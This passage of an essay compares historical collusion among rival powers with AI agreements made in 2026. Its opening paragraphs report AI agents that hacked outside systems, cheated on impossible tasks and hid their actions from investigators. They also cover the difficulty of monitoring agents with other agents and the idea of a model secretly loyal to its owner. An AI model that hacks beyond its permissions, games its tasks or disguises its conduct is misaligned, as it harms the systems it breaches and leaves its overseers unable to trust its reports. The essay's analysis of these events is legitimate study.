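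The incident doesn't show how often such things would happen in normal use. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran without their usual safeguards against hacking. The impossible tasks also gave them an unusually strong reason to cheat. METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and did not study whether the agents would have done anything worse. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report.

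In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives her personal view that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to AI taking over, starting with the company that built it. A commenter replies that the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete their tasks. The disagreement matters for predicting what AI systems would do with more power, but a conspirator would have a problem either way, because he can't safely put agents in charge of an army if they break their owner's rules merely to get a better score.

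A leader who replaced his staff with AI agents also couldn't easily check on them. METR had about 1,300 records of the agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and in about 7% of them an agent had at some point disguised what it was doing. Three investigators could not read all that, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found no sign that it lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out. The leader would face the same problem every day. He could have the agents monitor one another, or hire enough engineers to do it and risk one of them exposing him.

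## Cases in which rivals combined against outsiders

Rival powers have combined against weaker countries many times without AI. They partitioned Poland, set rules for taking land in Africa, divided eastern Europe in 1939, and later worked together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. These four cases give some idea of what such deals need to last, and a point of comparison for what governments and AI companies agreed in 2026.

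### The partitions of Poland

In 1772 Poland-Lithuania was one of the largest countries in Europe, but it had a small army, and any single member of its parliament could block the rest. Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and its gains alarmed Austria so much that Russia and Austria seemed close to war. Frederick II of Prussia promoted a plan for Russia, Austria and Prussia to each take land from Poland, which had no part in the quarrel. None of the three would gain so much that the others had to stop it.

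Austria's share of Poland had about 2.6 million people, Russia's 1.3 million and Prussia's fewer than 600,000. But Prussia's share joined two of its main territories and gave it control of most of Poland's foreign trade. Because the three powers wanted different things, they could find a division that satisfied all three at Poland's expense.

Russia, Prussia and Austria needed secrecy for only a few months to agree on the first partition of Poland. They negotiated in private in early 1772, announced the result that summer and then made the Polish parliament approve it.

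Prussia signed an alliance with Poland in 1790 and promised to help if anyone attacked it. When Russia invaded in 1792, Prussia refused to help, and the next year it joined Russia in a second partition of Poland. Austria was fighting France and got nothing. In January 1795 Austria and Russia agreed on a third partition without Prussia, which accepted its share in October. In the coalition model of Acemoglu and his co-authors, a partner who is left out loses everything, but Austria missed only one partition because its army was still too strong to ignore.

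Poland did not regain independence until 1918, apart from a small state that Napoleon set up in 1807 and that disappeared after his defeat. The three powers that had divided Poland all wanted to prevent its independence, since a successful revolt in one part would encourage Poles in the other two. In 1863 Prussia agreed to let Russian troops chase Polish rebels across its border.

Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary stopped cooperating against the Poles when they fought one another in the First World War and began competing for Polish support. Russia promised the Poles self-government in August 1914. Germany and Austria-Hungary proclaimed a Polish kingdom in November 1916, largely because they wanted Polish soldiers. AI owners with robot armies would not need outsiders as soldiers, so they would not have this reason to compete for their support.

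### The Berlin Conference

Fourteen states, including the United States and the Ottoman Empire, met in Berlin for more than three months in the winter of 1884–85 for a conference on Africa. No African government took part. Historians, including Simon Katzenellenbogen in his 1996 study *It Didn't Happen at Berlin*, have shown that the conference itself settled very few borders, although many people believe that European powers divided Africa among themselves there.

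The final treaty mostly set rules for competing. It promised free trade in the Congo basin and open shipping on the Congo and Niger rivers. A power that claimed a new stretch of coast had to tell the others and maintain some authority there. This rule mattered less than people often think, because it did not cover the interior and Europeans had already claimed much of the coast. Pairs of powers set most of the borders in later treaties, such as the 1890 treaty between Britain and Germany. Europeans controlled roughly a tenth of Africa around 1880 and about nine tenths by 1914.

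The rules lowered each power's risk of war with the others and gave it a chance to trade in places it didn't hold, but they did little to deter cheating. King Leopold II of Belgium won recognition for his private colony in the Congo partly by promising free trade. In the early 1890s he reserved most of its ivory and rubber for his own state and a few favoured companies. His agents took hostages and killed people to make villagers collect rubber. Estimates of the population loss run as high as ten million, although nobody had counted the population beforehand.

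The treaty also required its signatories to look after the welfare of Africans, who had no way to enforce the requirement. Belgium took the colony from Leopold only in 1908, after years of campaigning by missionaries and journalists.

The Brussels Act of 1890 is less famous but closer to today's chip controls. In it, the same powers and a few others restricted sales of modern rifles across most of tropical Africa. Their stated aim was to suppress the slave trade, but the restrictions also made Africans easier to conquer. Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia still obtained large numbers of rifles from France, Russia and Italy, each of which had hoped to use him, and in 1896 his army defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa.

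### The German–Soviet pact

On 23 August 1939 Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, which had denounced each other for years, signed a non-aggression treaty. A secret protocol put eastern Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and part of Romania in the Soviet sphere of influence, and western Poland and Lithuania in the German one. Germany and the Soviet Union both invaded Poland in September, and a second agreement later that month moved most of Lithuania to the Soviet sphere.

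Germany could now fight Britain and France without a war in the east, and it received Soviet grain and oil. The Soviet Union got land, German machinery and time to rearm. Stalin also hoped that the other powers would exhaust one another.

The partnership and mass killing were more closely connected in this case than in the other three. On 28 September 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union secretly promised to suppress Polish agitation aimed at each other's territory and to keep each other informed. Within months, German units murdered tens of thousands of educated Poles. In 1940 the Soviet secret police shot about 22,000 Polish officers and other prisoners. Historians have not shown that the two governments planned these massacres together, and neither needed the other's help to kill people it already controlled. An agreement among AI owners could contribute to killing in the same way, by letting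 each act without interference in its own territory.

Hans von Herwarth, a diplomat at the German embassy in Moscow, told an American colleague about the secret protocol the next day. The American government knew about the planned division a week before the war began, but this did not save Poland. Until 1989, the Soviet Union denied that the protocol existed.

Germany's main reason to keep the pact was its fear of fighting on two fronts. That fear weakened when France fell in June 1940, after six weeks. The Red Army had also fought badly in Finland, and Hitler became convinced that he could defeat it quickly. He attacked on 22 June 1941, 22 months after the pact, while Soviet trains were still delivering grain to Germany. Hitler badly overestimated his chances, and an owner who trusted their own AI too much could also overestimate their chances against a rival.

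### Keeping the bomb from everyone else

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep nuclear weapons from other countries while aiming thousands of them at each other. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of what became the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. Both put pressure on South Africa, as did several European governments, and no test took place.

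The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is commonly explained either as a cartel of nuclear-armed countries that want to keep the bomb from everyone else, or as a grand bargain that most countries joined because they gained from it. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the system needs both, because some countries will comply only if the superpowers collude to coerce them, and the superpowers can sustain that coercion only if most other countries comply willingly.

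Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 countries could build a bomb and the superpowers could coerce only five of them. If 25 countries accept the bargain, the superpowers can stop the rest. If only 15 accept it, ten countries will get the bomb, and some of the 15 may change their minds once their neighbours are armed.

The superpowers had to act together because a country under pressure from one could otherwise turn to the other for protection. According to Coe and Vaynman, they were willing because they had seen the bomb disrupt their alliances. France tested its first bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. China tested one in 1964, and by 1969 Chinese and Soviet soldiers were fighting on their border.

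Neither superpower was very tempted to cheat, because giving an ally the bomb could make the ally harder to control and would not have let either superpower defeat the other. A superpower had less reason to keep the bomb from an outsider when it badly needed that outsider's help. In the 1980s the United States tolerated much of Pakistan's nuclear programme because it wanted Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

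Coe and Vaynman support their theory with the history of the treaty's negotiation and enforcement, and with data on how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join or broke the rules. They conclude that the system has substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, although earlier studies had found otherwise. Their conclusion is hard to prove because nobody can observe a world without the treaty, but it is consistent with what happened. John F. Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. More than 30 have explored the option since the weapons were invented, and nine have them now.

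Outsiders gained too, because a country without a bomb is safer if its neighbours don't have one either. Ireland, a small neutral country, was the first to press the United Nations for such a treaty. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Forum, No. 8* (2015) includes the usual account of the bargain, in which other countries gave up the bomb partly in return for a promise of credible steps towards nuclear disarmament. The treaty also gave them a right to civilian nuclear technology. India refused to sign because it thought the terms unfair. Its objection had some merit, since the nuclear states still have more than 12,000 warheads and nobody can make them keep their promise.

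A similar treaty for AI would require outsiders to give up much more. Countries can become rich without nuclear weapons, as Japan and Germany did, but a country that gave up AGI would lose most of what it could produce in the future unless the owners shared theirs. Civilian nuclear power was a minor part of the 1968 bargain, but the equivalent promise to share AI's benefits would be outsiders' main gain.

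### The four cases compared

| Case | Who was excluded | What the rivals gained | What deterred betrayal | Need for secrecy | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partitions of Poland | Poland-Lithuania | Land, and no war over Russia's gains | One another's armies, and a shared fear of Polish revolt | A few months | 1772 to the First World War, with interruptions |
| Berlin Conference | African states and peoples | Rules for claims and trade, and less risk of war | Very little | None for the main treaty | About 30 years, often broken |
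| German–Soviet pact | Poland, the Baltic states, Finland and Romania | Land, supplies, and time or a free hand elsewhere | Germany's fear of a war on two fronts | Yes, but it leaked within a day | 22 months |
| Nuclear nonproliferation | Countries without the bomb, though many also gained | Fewer nuclear rivals and more obedient allies | Cheating brought little advantage | None for the treaty, some for its enforcement | Since 1970 |

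These four famous cases are not a fair sample, because deals that rivals considered and then dropped are much harder to find. Still, they fit the theory fairly well. The only partnership that collapsed within two years was the one in which one partner thought it could conquer the other. In the others, no partner expected to win everything by cheating.

Secrecy mattered less than the theory suggests. The Poles knew about the partitions once they had begun, but they were too weak to resist. Outsiders who had lost all their leverage would be in the same position if they discovered a pact between AI owners.

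The victims in these cases were also still useful to the rivals. Russia taxed and conscripted its Poles, and Leopold could not collect rubber without the Congolese. That limited the harm the rivals wanted to do, though people were still forced to work at gunpoint. None of the rivals tried to do without everybody else, so there is no direct historical test of whether such a plan would succeed.

### What governments agreed in 2026

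The agreements of 2026 vary a great deal in how much they commit anyone to do.

| Subject | What there is in writing | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel | A summary from each government | Political promise |
| Declaration by the American, Chinese and Russian presidents | A short text in four points | Political promise |
| Human involvement in major military action | An American official's account | Unclear |
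| Limits on renting out American AI chips | An American regulation | Binding law, imposed by one side |
| Calls to pace AI development | An essay and public replies | Voluntary promises |
| White House accord with AI companies | A signed text | Voluntary |

In May, Beijing confirmed that it would hold formal talks with Washington on AI. *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (South China Morning Post, 2026) notes that both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology. A similar concern about third parties led the superpowers to cooperate on nuclear weapons.

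The American and Chinese governments announced the details after Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' versions of the announcement, which match almost word for word. The main difference is the American text's use of "super intelligence", a term Donald Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Here the term means AI in general, including systems far short of superintelligence.

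Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that neither text specifies which incidents count. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Each government would first need to require its own companies to report such incidents. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results in September may be close to the most that relations between the two countries currently allow.

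Such a channel would mainly reduce the risk of accidental war, which would help everyone, but other countries have no part in it. According to VOA, Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals. Australia would have to rely on Washington or Beijing to tell it about similar incidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Vladimir Putin joined them for the first summit of all three. Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the text of their declaration. The three presidents supported reform of the United Nations, planned to produce more refined petroleum products, and said that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its powers. They also agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration doesn't mention AI.

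HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China* says it was unclear at first whether this was a joint declaration or a Chinese press release. But *Putin, Trump, Xi adopt Peace Declaration*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, says that the presidents adopted it, and the White House issued a statement with the same line, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used that line in 1985. In January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, the five permanent members of the Security Council repeated it.

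The passage on the court comes closest to a deal that harms outsiders. The court has wanted Putin for alleged war crimes since 2023, and the declaration says state officials must have immunity. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026), Jonathan Eyal of RUSI, a British research institute, called this pushback against international courts the most interesting part of the meeting and added, "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." Rulers who disagree about almost everything else evidently share an interest in shielding state officials from prosecution.

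Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, is the source for the only reported agreement on military AI. In a television interview on 20 November, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved when AI is used in military decisions. He also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that neither side would launch a major military operation without a person involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* reports that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would check it.

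Officials' accounts of such meetings deserve some caution. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared what the two governments published after their May summit and found that both claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it.

Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the rule would do little to stop a conspiracy, because a president who ordered his robots to attack would himself be the person involved. It would, however, make an accidental war between machines less likely.

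### Chips during the summit

Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. The rule was due to take effect on the day the presidents met, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will give a company from China or another restricted country access to more than a set amount of computing power. That amount is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and xAI had more than 250 times as many in Memphis in 2025.

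In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement four days before their non-aggression pact, and then supplied each other's war industries. The United States, by contrast, is trying to keep China and Russia from getting computing power, which is hard to reconcile with a secret pact between the owners of advanced AI. Its rule restricting remote access to AI chips doesn't show that the US government is united, though. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department stressed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and takes this as a sign of internal disagreement.

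The same rule affects outsiders by requiring a licence for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials think companies there might pass them on. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly. An American company can therefore put chips in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. The restricted list also includes some of the world's poorest countries, such as Haiti and the Central African Republic, because the United States already restricts arms sales to them.

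Other parts of the policy have loosened. The rule cancels a Biden administration plan for worldwide chip licences, which officials had never enforced. On balance, it shows that one owner can limit what more than 600 million people in five countries may buy, without colluding with anyone.

### What the companies agreed

The AI companies' own proposals began with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the speed of its progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic promised to take the first step by itself. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match that promise, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. These statements did not set a common limit on how fast the companies could advance.

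An agreement among competitors to slow AI development would worry lawyers, because price-fixing cartels also work by restricting supply. It could hurt outsiders by delaying new medicines or keeping prices high, but it could also help them by preventing a disaster. It would look more like a cartel if the companies set the pace themselves and used the delay to keep newcomers out, and less like one if independent inspectors published their findings.

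For now the American government is an obstacle to any such agreement. According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, Trump asked AI companies not to slow down, to stay ahead of China. Before the September summit he also wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed.

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, along with OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, joined Donald Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Yeni Şafak, *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*). Each company is supposed to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the process. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign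 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and doesn't establish a common auditor or test method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

These checks could catch a model that hacks other companies, as OpenAI's agents did in July. They are less suited to catching misconduct by an owner. The accord asks companies to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A model secretly loyal to a chief executive would be behaving as he intended. An outside auditor might still discover the loyalty, but the company chooses the auditor.

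The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Competitors have sometimes used such meetings to hide collusion. In the 1990s the makers of lysine, an animal-feed additive, created a working group in a trade association partly to disguise their price-fixing. That is a reason to publish the minutes of the AI companies' meetings, but it is not evidence that these companies are colluding. Rivals who wanted to plot in secret would also be unlikely to begin by signing a public document with the president.

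### Fears of a new Yalta

Smaller countries worried about the Shenzhen summit well before it took place. Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, warned of a "Yalta 2.0", referring to the 1945 conference at which Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin discussed the future of Europe. Poland and its neighbours ended up under Soviet control after that conference. tportal's *Nova Jalta na pomolu* reports similar fears in the Baltic countries and Taiwan. Vladimir Medinsky, Russia's chief negotiator, had said openly that he wanted a modern Yalta as a security system for Europe.

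Putin did little to calm these fears. When a Russian reporter in Shenzhen asked him whether this was a second Yalta, he pretended to think and then nodded, according to Respekt's *Žádná „druhá Jalta“ se nekoná. Zbytek světa si ji líbit nenechá*. He later said there had been nothing wrong with the first Yalta, since it had only confirmed the reality on the ground. Taiwan's government expected Taiwan to be a peripheral issue, but according to the Chinese account that Kang cites, Trump told Xi that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence.

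Ukraine has a more immediate problem with one AI owner, Musk, who travelled to Shenzhen for the summit. The Straits Times reports that his company SpaceX has intermittently slowed a military satellite service that Ukraine uses to launch its drones. Zelensky said nobody had given him a clear reason. At war, Ukraine depends on a service that a foreign company can slow without any pact with Russia.

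There are good reasons to doubt that the three powers could divide the world even if they wanted to. The Diplomat's *Why China Is Not Interested in Great Power Carve-ups* (2025) argues that China would distrust any such bargain, because foreign powers once carved out spheres of influence in China, and because its claim to Taiwan would look negotiable if great powers traded territory. But governments often make exceptions for themselves, which weakens this argument. Eurasia Review's *A New Yalta* (2026) argues that the three lack both the trust and the shared aims for a joint directorate. This fits the results of the summit, which produced no major breakthroughs according to Lotz (2026), *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*.

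The rivals also are still seeking outside partners. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July, most of them in poorer parts of the world, according to Asia Times (2026). Owners who had agreed to keep AI from everyone else would have no reason to form such partnerships.

None of this rules out a secret agreement. The public part of the German–Soviet pact didn't mention dividing Poland, and the enmity between the two governments had misled nearly everyone. But the published texts of 2026 contain no promise to keep AI from other countries. The most important action any of the three took that month made chips harder for the other two to get. A pact would be easier to suspect if Washington dropped its controls on China while both governments tightened theirs on everybody else.
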